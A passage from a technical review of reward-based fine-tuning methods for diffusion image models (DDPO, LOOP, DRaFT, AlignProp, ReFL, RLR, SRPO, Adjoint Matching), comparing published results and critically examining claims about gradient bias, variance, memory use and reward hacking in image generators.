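| Method | Colour | Shape | Texture |
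|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 |
| REINFORCE | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 |
| DDPO with PPO clipping | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 |
| LOOP, K = 2 | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 |
| LOOP, K = 3 | 0.752 | 0.622 | 0.735 |
| LOOP, K = 4 | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 |

With four images per prompt, LOOP scored 18 to 25% higher than plain REINFORCE and 9 to 18% higher than DDPO. Its aesthetic reward was 15% higher than DDPO's (7.71 against 6.68), but its reward for matching the prompt was only 2% higher. Adding a baseline to REINFORCE clearly helped only on texture. On colour and shape, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

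These gains are per training prompt. LOOP with K = 4 generates and scores four times as many images per prompt as DDPO, and its running time grows accordingly, while peak memory hardly changes. With K = 2, it uses twice as many images and does about as well as DDPO. Some of the advantage at K = 4 may therefore come from averaging over more images. The paper's proof says that LOOP reduces the variance by a factor of K², but averaging K independent estimates reduces it only by a factor of K, which a batch K times as large would also achieve. Showing that LOOP is more efficient per reward query would require comparing the methods at an equal number of queries.

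LOOP has no KL penalty. The paper justifies this partly by citing Black and colleagues, who found that the penalty made no difference to final performance. That is compatible with the results for DPOK and PRDP, where the penalty mainly protected qualities that the reward did not measure. To check for such side effects, the LOOP paper measured how much images for the same prompt differed from each other, using four animal prompts and the aesthetic reward. LOOP with K = 4 kept more variety than DDPO on all four prompts while also scoring higher.

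## Aesthetic scores and DRaFT: backpropagating the reward through sampling

Clark and colleagues' method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), uses the reward's gradient, which DDPO ignores. They tested it with the same aesthetic reward, 45 animal prompts and base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, that Black and colleagues had used. Their experiment was the first direct comparison of the two approaches on one reward.

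### The sampler as a recurrent network

A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, each time to its own previous output. The reverse process has this form, so DRaFT treats a whole run of the sampler as one function of the parameters θ, the prompt c and the starting noise x_T. It then increases the expected reward of the function's output by gradient ascent:

E[ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ]

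Clark and colleagues used DDIM, a sampler that adds no noise after the starting noise. Each of its 50 steps first estimates the clean latent from the current one:

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / α_t

It then mixes this estimate with the predicted noise to reach the next, lower noise level:

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂_0 + σ_{t−1} ε_θ(x_t, c, t)

Here ε_θ is the network's noise prediction, and α_t and σ_t are the fixed proportions of image and noise in x_t. (In DDPO, σ_t was the strength of the noise that the sampler added at step t.)

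All of these operations are differentiable. The backward pass starts with the gradient of the aesthetic score with respect to the pixels and goes through the decoder to the final latent, then back through the sampling steps. At each step, it adds that step's contribution to the gradient for θ. It then multiplies the gradient with respect to x_{t−1} by the step's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of x_{t−1} with respect to x_t, to get the gradient with respect to x_t.

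### Memory

The backward pass needs the network's activations, or intermediate results, from every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) developed a very similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. They estimated that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB of memory for a single image, so 50 chained steps would take about 1 TB.

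Two techniques, which Clark and colleagues also used, reduced this memory. Low-rank adapters cut the trainable parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and the memory to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing then cut the memory to 15 GB. The sampler stores only the latent that enters each step, and the backward pass recomputes the activations one step at a time. Fifty latents of 16,384 numbers take up about 3 MB, so the number of steps hardly affects memory, but the network has to evaluate every step a second time.

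### Where the gradient stops

DRaFT-K runs all 50 sampling steps but differentiates only the last K. It applies a stop-gradient to the latent that enters those K steps, which leaves the latent's value unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. This truncation biases the gradient because it leaves out the effect of θ on the earlier states.

With K = 1, nearly all the computation goes into generating an image that is used for one short backward pass. DRaFT-LV, for "low variance", computes additional gradients from each image. It adds fresh noise to the finished latent to return it to the noise level of the last step, denoises it again and adds the new reward gradient to the first. Clark and colleagues found that two such repetitions made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, with about 10% more computation.

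"Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards" also shows that Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), an earlier method introduced with the preference model ImageReward, fits into the same algorithm. ReFL stops the gradient at a random step near the end of sampling and skips the remaining steps, using the estimate x̂_0 as the final image. If it always chose the last step, it would be identical to DRaFT-1. AlignProp differs from DRaFT-K only in drawing a new K for each update.

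| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | Image that is scored |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All 50 | Finished image |
| DRaFT-K | Last K | Finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | Last step, repeated with fresh noise | Finished image and its re-denoised copies |
| ReFL | One random step among the last 20 | One-step estimate from that step |
| AlignProp | Last K, with K random between 0 and 50 | Finished image |

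### The comparison with DDPO

Clark and colleagues report that their methods maximise the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than Black and colleagues' algorithms. They don't define "faster", but the accompanying plot compares sample efficiency and its caption gives DDPO's result in reward queries, so the factor most likely refers to the number of images scored rather than to updates or hours. If so, DRaFT needs fewer than 250 images, or about 60 updates at the batch size of four that Clark and colleagues used, to match the score of 7.4 that DDPO reached after 50,000 images.

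The 7.4 comes from a rerun that Black, one of DDPO's developers, carried out for Clark and colleagues, not from the faulty implementation. This removes one common reason to distrust a baseline, which is that the people who ran it did not develop the method.

Comparing the methods by reward queries does not unfairly favour DRaFT-1, because it also uses the least compute per image. If a forward pass through the network takes 1 unit of compute and a backward pass takes 2, DRaFT-1 uses 50 units to sample an image and 2 to differentiate the last step. DDPO also uses 50 for sampling, but its update runs a forward and a backward pass for every step, which brings the total to 200. Full DRaFT with checkpointing also uses 200. These figures leave out the decoder and the reward model, which only the DRaFT methods have to differentiate, but both take little compute compared with 50 network evaluations.

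Prabhudesai and colleagues timed AlignProp and DDPO on the same four GPUs, with the preference model HPSv2 as the reward. AlignProp reached a score of 0.28 in 48 minutes and DDPO in about 23 hours. They report that AlignProp was about 25 times more efficient in both time and data. However, the pretrained model already scored 0.274, so the ratio describes only the first small part of the improvement. After 100 epochs, AlignProp had reached 0.330 and DDPO 0.287. On the aesthetic reward, AlignProp scored 8.94 and DDPO 7.18, and on animals outside the training set they scored 8.71 and 6.82.

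Both comparisons used smooth rewards built on CLIP, where the pathwise estimator should do best. The factor of 200 is still far below the 16,000 samples in the Gaussian example. This is probably because aesthetic scores respond to broad changes in style, which a small adapter can make by moving relatively few parameters in a consistent direction.

### Why fewer steps worked better

Full backpropagation was the weakest of the DRaFT variants. Clark and colleagues trained each variant for 10,000 updates on HPSv2 and tested it on prompts from the same benchmark:

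| Steps that receive a gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2695 |
| 50 | 0.3033 |
| 30 | 0.3116 |
| 10 | 0.3431 |
| 5 | 0.3500 |
| 1 | 0.3467 |
| 1, with re-noising (DRaFT-LV) | 0.3536 |

ReFL scored 0.3427, slightly below DRaFT-1. On the aesthetic reward, too, results became worse as K rose above 10.

Clark and colleagues attribute this to exploding gradients. An early step's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by the Jacobians of all the later steps, and if each one stretched it by 10%, fifty would make it about 117 times as large. The measured gradient norms did grow with K. Clipping the gradient to a very small norm helped DRaFT-50 substantially but did not close the gap, while DRaFT-1 trained almost equally well at every clipping level.

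Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, but the DRaFT-K and DRaFT-1 gradients also differed in direction. For K above 30, they were nearly at right angles. The one-step gradient is therefore a poor approximation of the full gradient, and it works because it is a good update direction in its own right.

It also changes far more than the last step, because all steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching the trained adapter on for only part of the sampling run. The images changed substantially only when the adapter was active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, and using it in the early steps also affected the result.

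Prabhudesai and colleagues agree that full backpropagation fails. In their runs, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. But their truncation results conflict with those of Clark and colleagues, with scores of 0.291 for K = 1, 0.314 for K = 10 and 0.330 for a random K. Neither group explains the difference. Training length may partly explain it, because Clark and colleagues' one-step version eventually scored 0.347, higher than any AlignProp run, and AlignProp's one-step run may have stopped too early. The best K probably depends on the training settings, and K = 50 appears to be a bad choice in both.

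### Collapse to near-identical images

In the aesthetic test, the images improved at first, but then the models began producing very similar high-scoring pictures. Clark and colleagues tried several remedies. Randomly switching off as much as 95% of the aesthetic classifier did not prevent the loss of variety. Adding a bonus for differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures overly stylised.

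Shrinking the adapter after training worked best. Multiplying its weights by a number below 1 moves the model part of the way back to the pretrained one. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and checked the results with PickScore. Shrinking the adapter preserved more of the PickScore gain than early stopping or a KL penalty did. But they applied the penalty only at the last denoising step, so the comparison does not cover the penalty that DPOK and PRDP apply at every step.

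Scoring images with a model that wasn't used in training also gives a rough idea of how much of an improvement is real. Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Some shortfall is natural because the two models measure somewhat different things, but much of the gain was evidently specific to the model used as the reward.

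Some of the improvement was clearly genuine. Clark and colleagues also used DRaFT-LV to fine-tune a model on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the fine-tuned model nearly always drew the scene correctly, while the pretrained model did so less than half the time. Black and colleagues had trained a model on scenes of this kind using DDPO, with a reward based on LLaVA's verbal descriptions of the images. A differentiable preference model that compares the image with the prompt can serve the same purpose.

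### A differentiable version of the JPEG reward

Clark and colleagues also adapted the file-size task. They rewrote JPEG compression and decompression in a framework that can differentiate them, with c for compression and d for decompression, and used the reward

r(x_0) = −|x_0 − d(c(x_0))|²

DDPO's reward was the image's size in bytes. Clark and colleagues instead fixed the compression ratio at 4 and measured the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the image and its compressed version.

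JPEG file size and reconstruction error usually rise and fall together, because an image with little fine texture compresses to a small file and loses little in the process. But one can fall while the other rises. JPEG describes each small block of an image by a set of frequency coefficients and rounds them to multiples of a step size. If the step size is 10, a coefficient of 4 becomes 0, which takes up almost no space but leaves a squared error of 16. A coefficient of 40 takes up more space but leaves no error.

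After training, the images had plain backgrounds and smooth foregrounds. Reversing the sign of the reward produced busy, detailed images, and overtraining on this version gave an octopus more than eight arms. The images resemble those that Black and colleagues got when they used file size as the reward. But they don't show how many bytes DRaFT saved, so we can't tell from this experiment which method is better at reducing file size.

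Prabhudesai and colleagues instead trained a CLIP network to predict DDPO's file-size reward, then used that network's gradient. This keeps the original goal but adds the network's prediction errors.

In object detection, a detector's confidence can similarly replace a count. Clark and colleagues used confidence scores and the sizes of the detector's bounding boxes to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market. Prabhudesai and colleagues removed books in the same way.

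Rewriting a reward in differentiable form is therefore often possible and allows the use of the more efficient methods, but it also changes which images score highest. Clark and colleagues deliberately demonstrated this risk by training a model to respond to the prompt "mouse" with pictures that an image classifier labels as a cat. The fine-tuned model drew animals that were still shaped like mice but had cat-like fur, which was enough to raise the differentiable score. A developer can guard against such results by training on the rewritten reward and using the original reward to choose among the saved models, since this requires only the original reward's value, not its gradient.

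### Reaching the early steps

Backpropagating through only the last sampling steps makes it harder to train composition. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their trained adapter for ten steps at a time and found that the early steps mostly determined what the image showed, while the late steps determined its fine detail. Researchers have recently tried to train the early steps without the memory use and exploding gradients of backpropagating through the full chain. Much of this work uses FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as Stable Diffusion.

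Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, replace the chain with two long steps. The sampler first produces an image in 25 ordinary steps without storing activations. The method then picks two random times k > j, where time 1 is pure noise and time 0 is the finished image, and uses the velocity at each to jump ahead:

x̂_j = x_k − (k − j) v_θ(x_k)

x̂_0 = x_j − j v_θ(x_j)

The estimates only provide a path for the gradient. The reward model scores the actual image, and the second jump starts from the actual x_j. The gradient passes through a single Jacobian, and LeapAlign multiplies the term containing that Jacobian by 0.3 to limit the term's size.

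Liang and colleagues trained on HPSv2.1, a newer version of HPSv2, and raised the score from 0.308 to 0.409. ReFL reached 0.385 and DRaFT-LV reached 0.386. Without the term that links the two steps, the score still reached 0.406, so nearly all of the gain came from gradients computed separately for each step.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, take this further. A finished sample equals the starting noise minus the sum of all the velocities, each multiplied by its step size h_i. Their simplest variant recomputes a few randomly chosen velocities with gradients switched on and treats the latents that enter them as constants:

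∂x_0/∂θ ≈ −Σ h_i ∂v_θ(x_i)/∂θ

This variant has no Jacobians left to multiply, and its memory use depends only on how many velocities it recomputes. On FLUX.1-dev it scored 0.408, compared with 0.406 for LeapAlign. Adding one weakened Jacobian raised the score to 0.412.

Wang and colleagues also found that ReFL works better when the reward model scores the finished image instead of the usual one-step estimate, which can be blurry. This change improved ReFL on all five of their measures, with HPSv2.1 rising from 0.393 to 0.399.

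It is less clear how much training the early steps improves composition. Both groups used GenEval, a rule-based benchmark that checks whether an image has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. When Liang and colleagues trained on prompts written for such tasks, LeapAlign scored 0.742, ahead of every method that trains only late steps. When Wang and colleagues trained on general prompts, DRaFT-LV scored 0.683 and LeapAlign scored 0.674, even though DRaFT-LV sends a gradient only to the last step.

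Liang and colleagues also tested MixGRPO, a policy-gradient method, with the same reward, prompts and number of updates. MixGRPO scored 0.723, compared with 0.710 for the best of the earlier reward-gradient methods. On counting it even beat LeapAlign, by 80.0% to 72.5%. The same number of updates can take different amounts of computation, but the result shows that a method can fit a reward model faster and still gain less on a separate test of composition.

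### Diversity and reward hacking

The early steps also determine much of the variety among images, so training them can be harmful. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) tracked a ReFL run on HPSv2.1 and found that diversity fell steadily as the reward rose. Faces grew more alike, and the same spots of light appeared in the backgrounds. ReFL sent gradients only to late steps, but all steps share the same weights, so the early steps changed too.

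Their first remedy needs no new training. The pretrained model runs the early steps, which fix the composition and poses, and the fine-tuned model runs the rest. With the pretrained model running 10 of the 40 steps, the images were more varied and still looked good. Using it for more than 10 steps lowered the quality, because the fine-tuned model had learned to make many of its improvements early.

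ImageReFL therefore trains the model to improve images late in sampling. It adds noise to a real photograph up to an intermediate level, lets the model denoise it, and backpropagates the reward through the final step. The ordinary denoising loss and an occasional standard ReFL update keep the model from overfitting. Sorokin and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model needed only the last 10 steps to match or exceed the quality ReFL reached with 30.

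This use of the early steps is fairly new. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) observes that earlier methods treated the steps unequally for efficiency or better gradients, not to preserve diversity.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) take a different view of the early steps in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. Their method, Direct-Align from Tencent, adds known noise to a finished image. Subtracting the same noise would restore the image exactly, whatever the noise level. Direct-Align subtracts most of it and uses the network's prediction to remove the small remainder. The result is clear enough for a reward model to score even at high noise levels, and the gradient passes through only one network evaluation.

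The researchers trained models on different parts of the noise range and compared the results. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared three versions of an image and marked the worst one if it was oversaturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. They most often marked the version from the model trained on the last quarter of the range. Late steps control texture and colour, where reward models have known biases. HPSv2, for example, tends to score reddish images higher, and PickScore purple ones.

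Shen and colleagues then compared several methods on FLUX.1-dev, all with HPSv2.1 as the reward, and had trained annotators rate the images. DanceGRPO is a policy-gradient method that applies GRPO to flow-matching models.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | Rated excellent overall | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.289 | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 4.7% | 24 |
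| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 29.4% | 5.3 |

ReFL and DanceGRPO reached almost the same reward, but DanceGRPO took 30 times as long. AlignProp had a similar advantage over DDPO on a much smaller model. Every method that raised the reward also lowered the share of images rated excellent. This included Direct-Align, so training the early steps did not prevent reward hacking by itself.

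These increases were also modest. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, ReFL raised the same score by about eight times as much. Apart from GenEval's rules, they judged the images only with models trained to predict preferences or rate quality. To guard against reward hacking, they stopped images that scored above 0.55 from contributing a gradient, but the best average score was 0.41, so this threshold can rarely have had any effect.

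SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization) keeps Direct-Align but changes the reward. It scores the same image twice, once with a desirable phrase such as "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with an undesirable one such as "CG Render", and trains on the difference. A bias that raises both scores equally, such as a general preference for red, cancels out. The share of images rated excellent rose from 5.3% to 29.4%, while the HPSv2.1 score did not change.

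Part of this improvement comes from a better target, since SRPO trained for realism and realism was one of the qualities annotators rated. But the large difference between SRPO and Direct-Align comes from the reward, because both pass its gradient to the model in the same way. The reward is the difference between two scores, and computing it requires only their values, so a policy-gradient method could use it too.

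## Removing the bias of truncated backpropagation: the recursive likelihood ratio estimator

Truncated backpropagation saves memory and limits exploding gradients, but it gives a biased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward. In *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the reward gradient for the last denoising step and use score-function estimates to recover the part of the gradient that truncation omits. They call the combination the recursive likelihood ratio (RLR) estimator.

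### The terms that truncation drops

Let B_t be the direct effect of the parameters on step t, which is the derivative of x_{t−1} with respect to θ while x_t stays fixed. Let J_t be the step's Jacobian. For one run of the sampler, the chain rule gives

∇_θ r(x_0) = ∇r · (B_1 + J_1 B_2 + J_1 J_2 B_3 + … + J_1 ⋯ J_{T−1} B_T)

Each term is the effect of the parameters at one step. DRaFT-K keeps the first K terms, so with 50 steps DRaFT-1 keeps ∇r · B_1 and drops the other 49. The bias is the average of the dropped terms. That average is generally not zero, and generating more images does not shrink it.

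The bias does little harm if the dropped terms point the same way as the remaining ones, but it can reverse an update. Suppose that increasing a parameter adds 1 to the reward through the last step and subtracts 3 through the earlier steps. The true effect is −2, but DRaFT-1 computes +1 and increases the parameter.

### First-order, half-order and zeroth-order estimates

Ren and colleagues classify gradient estimators by how much of the computation each one differentiates. The first-order estimator is the pathwise estimator in the formula above, which differentiates through the whole chain.

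The zeroth-order estimate requires no differentiation. At step t, the sampler runs the network with parameters θ + s·e_t, where e_t is fresh Gaussian noise with one value per parameter and s is a small constant. The estimate is r(x_0) e_t / s, and updating along it moves the parameters towards perturbations that came with high rewards.

The half-order estimate uses the noise ε_j that the sampler adds to the latent anyway. Let m be the mean of x_{j−1} just before the sampler adds this noise, written as a function of θ, with the state h steps earlier as a fixed starting point. The estimate is

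r(x_0) · (ε_j/σ_j) · ∂m/∂θ

The half-order estimator backpropagates through h denoising steps but needs only the reward's value. With h = 1, m is the ordinary mean μ_θ(x_j, j), and the expression is the reward times the gradient of the step's log-probability. DDPO sums this product over all steps, so ordinary reinforcement learning for diffusion models is a half-order method with a chain length of one.

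| Estimator | Unbiased | Variance | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Yes | Small | Large |
| Half-order | Yes | Medium | Medium |
| Zeroth-order | Yes | Large | Small |
| Truncated backpropagation | No | Small | Medium |

This ranking assumes a reasonably smooth reward. Mohamed and colleagues' steep cosine reverses the order of the pathwise and score-function estimates, and exploding gradients can do the same in a long chain. Terminology also varies between papers. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses "zeroth-order" for any method that needs only reward values, including DDPO.

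### Assembling the estimator

Each RLR update assigns the denoising steps to three kinds of estimate:

- For the last step, RLR backpropagates the reward and computes ∇r · B_1, as DRaFT-1 does.
- For a short segment at a random position in the chain, it uses a half-order estimate. The segments in the experiments had a length of 2.
- For all remaining steps, it perturbs the parameters and uses zeroth-order estimates.

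The sum accounts for every step wherever the segment falls. Memory stays low because the perturbed steps store no activations.

Some evidence supports treating the last step differently. Lee and colleagues found that estimates from reward values become noisier towards the end of sampling. Many estimates from reward gradients are instead badly biased at the early steps, when the image is still noisy, because they use the reward of a one-step guess at the finished image.

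The last-step term needs a differentiable reward, but the other two do not, because the local backpropagation passes through the denoising network, not the reward model. For a reward such as file size, a developer would have to estimate the last step's gradient with one of the other two methods. Many samplers add no noise at that step, so only parameter perturbation would work there. The reduced estimator would then combine a policy gradient that has a slightly longer local chain with random search over the parameters. Ren and colleagues trained only on differentiable reward models, and their ablation always keeps the reward-gradient term, so the experiments don't show how well the reduced estimator works.

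### Is the variance really lower?

Ren and colleagues conclude that RLR has lower variance than either parameter perturbation or reinforcement learning. The comparison with parameter perturbation follows from their ranking of estimators, because RLR replaces some zeroth-order estimates with less noisy ones. The comparison with reinforcement learning does not follow, because with 50 steps, RLR uses zeroth-order estimates for about 47 of them, while DDPO uses half-order estimates for those steps, which they rank as less noisy.

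The difference could be large. In the Gaussian example with a linear reward, the ratio of variance to squared signal was about the number of noisy coordinates, which is 16,384 for a Stable Diffusion latent. With parameter perturbation, the ratio is about the number of trainable parameters, so it is about 49 times as large for an adapter with 800,000 parameters, like the one Prabhudesai and colleagues used.

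The published formula also multiplies the noise by the raw reward, without subtracting a baseline. With an aesthetic score of 5 and the perturbation size of 0.001 that Ren and colleagues used, each perturbed step adds noise with a standard deviation of about 5,000 to every parameter's gradient estimate. If scores typically differ from their mean by 0.5, subtracting the mean would reduce this to about 500.

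A longer local chain does not necessarily help either. Consider an example with two Gaussian steps that share parameters, a linear reward on their sum, and the mean reward as the baseline. The ordinary policy gradient uses the noise from both steps, and its ratio of variance to squared signal is d + 1, where d is the number of coordinates. A half-order estimate with a chain length of 2 uses only the noise from the later step, and its ratio is 2d + 1. Local backpropagation improves on perturbing the parameters, but in this example it is worse than DDPO's estimate.

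### Is the estimator unbiased?

Ren and colleagues prove that the average of the RLR estimate equals the gradient of the expected reward. Two qualifications apply.

The objective in the proof is the expected reward of a model with randomly perturbed parameters, which is a smoothed version of the original objective and has a different gradient. If the reward depends on a parameter as sin(kθ), perturbations of size s shrink the gradient by a factor of exp(−k²s²/2). With s = 0.001, the estimate is 0.5% too small for k = 100 and 39% too small for k = 1,000. The bias is negligible unless tiny changes in the parameters change the reward sharply. Smoothing also gives a step-shaped reward a usable gradient, which is why parameter perturbation works on rewards that have no usable gradient of their own.

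The other problem is that the printed formula counts the last denoising step twice. The reward-gradient term covers it in every update. The random segment covers it again if it starts there, and otherwise the set of perturbed steps does. The average of the printed formula is therefore the full gradient plus a second copy of ∇r · B_1, the DRaFT-1 gradient. The proof, which works through a three-step chain, avoids this by handling each step once. Leaving the last step out of both the segment and the perturbed set would fix the formula. *RLR (Recursive Likelihood Ratio)*, a documentation page for an independent implementation, repeats the formula with the same sets. The extra weight on the last step is not necessarily harmful, but it is the same kind of bias that the method aims to remove.

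### Results on images and video

Ren and colleagues compared RLR with DDPO and AlignProp on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, using prompts that they had left out of training. These are the results on prompts from HPD v2, the dataset behind the HPSv2 preference model, with HPSv2 scores multiplied by 100:

| Method | HPSv2, SD 1.4 | HPSv2, SD 2.1 | Aesthetic, SD 1.4 | Aesthetic, SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
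| No fine-tuning | 22.08 | 23.32 | 4.42 | 4.57 |
| DDPO | 22.79 | 24.56 | 5.52 | 5.62 |
| AlignProp | 27.02 | 27.40 | 6.02 | 6.11 |
| RLR | 29.22 | 30.98 | 6.65 | 6.94 |

RLR also scored highest with two other preference models and on a second set of prompts, so it came first in all 16 comparisons. The tables give one number per method and don't show how much scores varied between runs.

The short training runs favoured methods that learn from few images. The published training curves cover 200 updates for the aesthetic score and 500 for HPSv2, with a batch size of 4 and two batches per update. On the eight GPUs available, 500 updates use at most about 32,000 images, or only 4,000 if the batch size is the total across GPUs. When Clark and colleagues reran DDPO, it needed 50,000 reward queries to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4. The comparison therefore shows that DDPO learns slowly, but doesn't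 show what score it would reach with more training.

RLR used 22.4 GB of memory, DDPO 12.4 GB and AlignProp 103.9 GB. Most of AlignProp's total was ordinary system memory, because this implementation moved stored activations there. Prabhudesai and colleagues recomputed the activations instead and estimated 15 GB for a single image, so much of the gap probably comes from the implementation.

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the text-to-video model VideoCrafter and tested it on the benchmark VBench. RLR raised the weighted average from 79.97 to 84.61, compared with 80.78 for DDPO and 83.45 for VADER, which backpropagates the reward through a truncated chain. The largest gain was in the amount of motion, which rose from 53.46 to 70.69 (66.94 for VADER). Their table doesn't support the large lead they report in aesthetic quality, where RLR scored 66.15, VADER 66.04 and the commercial model Gen-2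 66.96.

Restricting the random segment to certain steps can also target a known weakness. To improve pictures of hands, Ren and colleagues placed the segment only between steps 30 and 40 and gave the early, middle and late steps different prompts, from a rough outline to fine detail. The HPSv2 score rose to 25.80, compared with 23.58 for RLR with ordinary prompts. The different prompts also raised the score of the model without fine-tuning, from 20.50 to 21.68, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of where the segment is placed.

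### What the ablation shows

Ren and colleagues removed parts of the estimator in turn, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the HPD v2 prompts:

| Version | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step reward gradient only | 23.66 | 5.78 | 18.43 |
| With the half-order segment | 26.70 | 5.92 | 19.28 |
| With parameter perturbation | 27.07 | 6.23 | 20.11 |
| Full RLR | 29.22 | 6.65 | 21.38 |

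They see parameter perturbation's advantage over the half-order segment as evidence that unbiasedness matters, because perturbation can cover all the remaining steps and a short segment cannot. But the difference on HPSv2 is only 0.37. Adding the segment alone raised the score by 3.04, more than half of the full method's gain over the last-step gradient, even though the estimate was still biased.

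Parameter perturbation also trains the model to score well even when its parameters shift slightly, which could prevent collapse independently of the gradient estimate. A run that perturbs the parameters but leaves out the zeroth-order terms would separate the two effects.

The same experiments show that bias can do less harm than variance. Training with the last-step gradient, which drops 49 of the 50 terms, scored higher than DDPO on all four reward models.

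A later version, *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2026), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Its title and abstract now call the method half-order, and the abstract still describes the estimator as unbiased with lower variance than other methods. No independent group appears to have replicated the scores.

### Does truncation cause collapse?

Ren and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic reward, backpropagating through the last 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps. Rewards fell sharply within 200 updates, and they fell further when fewer steps were used. Clark and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the same model and reward. DRaFT-1, which backpropagates through only the last step, learned quickly, and results deteriorated only when the number of steps rose above 10.

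The two groups use "collapse" for different failures. Ren and colleagues use it for images that turn into pure noise while the reward falls. Clark and colleagues use it for models that converge on near-identical images whose reward stays high.

Several aspects of the set-up are unlikely to explain the conflict. Both groups used 50 sampling steps, low-rank adapters, the Adam optimiser and a guidance weight of 7.5. RLR needs a sampler that adds noise, while Clark and colleagues mainly used one that doesn't, but they report similar results with a noisy sampler.

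The learning rate is a more plausible cause. Adam rescales gradients, so a small but consistent gradient moves the parameters about as far per update as a large one, while a gradient that keeps changing direction moves them less. If DRaFT-1 gives the most consistent gradient, it will improve fastest at a suitable learning rate and overshoot first at one that is too high. Ren and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.0005, for their image experiments. Testing this explanation would require tuning the learning rate separately for each K. Clark and colleagues also used different prompts for the aesthetic reward, 45 animal names.

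The papers can also be compared on HPSv2, but only by gains, because they report different starting scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4. One-step backpropagation gained 1.6 points in the ablation by Ren and colleagues and 1.7 in a run by Prabhudesai and colleagues, but 7.7 in the run by Clark and colleagues, which used 10,000 updates. Full RLR gained 7.1. A long, stable run with the biased gradient therefore improved the score about as much as RLR did.

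Backpropagating through all 50 steps avoids truncation bias, but it was the weakest variant Clark and colleagues tested, which suggests that bias was not the main obstacle. Tan and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *EasyTune* for models that generate human motion. Their step-aware method improved the match between motion and text by 7.7% more than full backpropagation, and trained 7.3 times as fast.

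Backpropagating through a few more steps can still help. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes a video model, reports overall scores of 53.16, 54.36, 55.05 and 55.38 for K = 1, 2, 3 and 4, while peak memory rose from 56 to 75 GB. The score gain from K = 3 to K = 4 was close to the variation between runs. These models did not collapse at K = 1, so truncation alone is not enough to cause the failure that Ren and colleagues observed.

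## Adjoint Matching and its gradient-free version: estimating the slope of future reward

Truncated backpropagation and RLR both directly estimate how the parameters affect the finished image's reward. Adjoint Matching first estimates how each intermediate state should change to increase the final reward, then trains the network by regression, much as in pretraining, to make that change. The first step relies on the value function, which DPOK used as a baseline.

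### The value function and its gradient

With a KL penalty of weight β, the value V(x_t) of an unfinished state is the expected final reward under the best possible fine-tuned model, minus the penalties on the remaining steps. This equals

V(x_t) = β log E[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t ]

where the average is over the finished samples that the pretrained model would produce from x_t. Suppose x_t leads equally often to two images, with rewards 0 and 1. The value is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.93 for β = 0.1, because a weaker penalty lets the fine-tuned model steer towards the better image more often.

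The gradient of V is the correction that the sampler needs. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the pretrained probability of each finished image by exp(r/β). Adding noise to images from that distribution gives the following density at noise level t:

p*_t(x) = p_t(x) exp(V(x)/β) / Z

Here p_t is the pretrained model's density at the same noise level. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x gives

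∇log p*_t(x) = ∇log p_t(x) + ∇V(x)/β

A fixed formula converts a network's noise or velocity prediction into ∇log p_t. The ideal fine-tuned network therefore outputs the pretrained prediction plus a known multiple of ∇V. ∇V is hard to estimate because V averages over every image that x_t could still become.

### Steering the sampler

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, treat fine-tuning as a stochastic control problem. A sampling step of length h becomes

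x_{t−h} = x_t + h [ b(x_t, t) + σ_t u(x_t, t) ] + √h σ_t ε

where b is the pretrained model's drift and u is the correction that training adds. Dividing the reward by β in advance removes β from the formulas that follow. The task is then to maximise

E[ r(x_0) − ½ ∫ |u(x_t, t)|² dt ]

The second term is the step penalty from DPOK in continuous time. The optimal correction is u* = σ_t ∇V(x_t).

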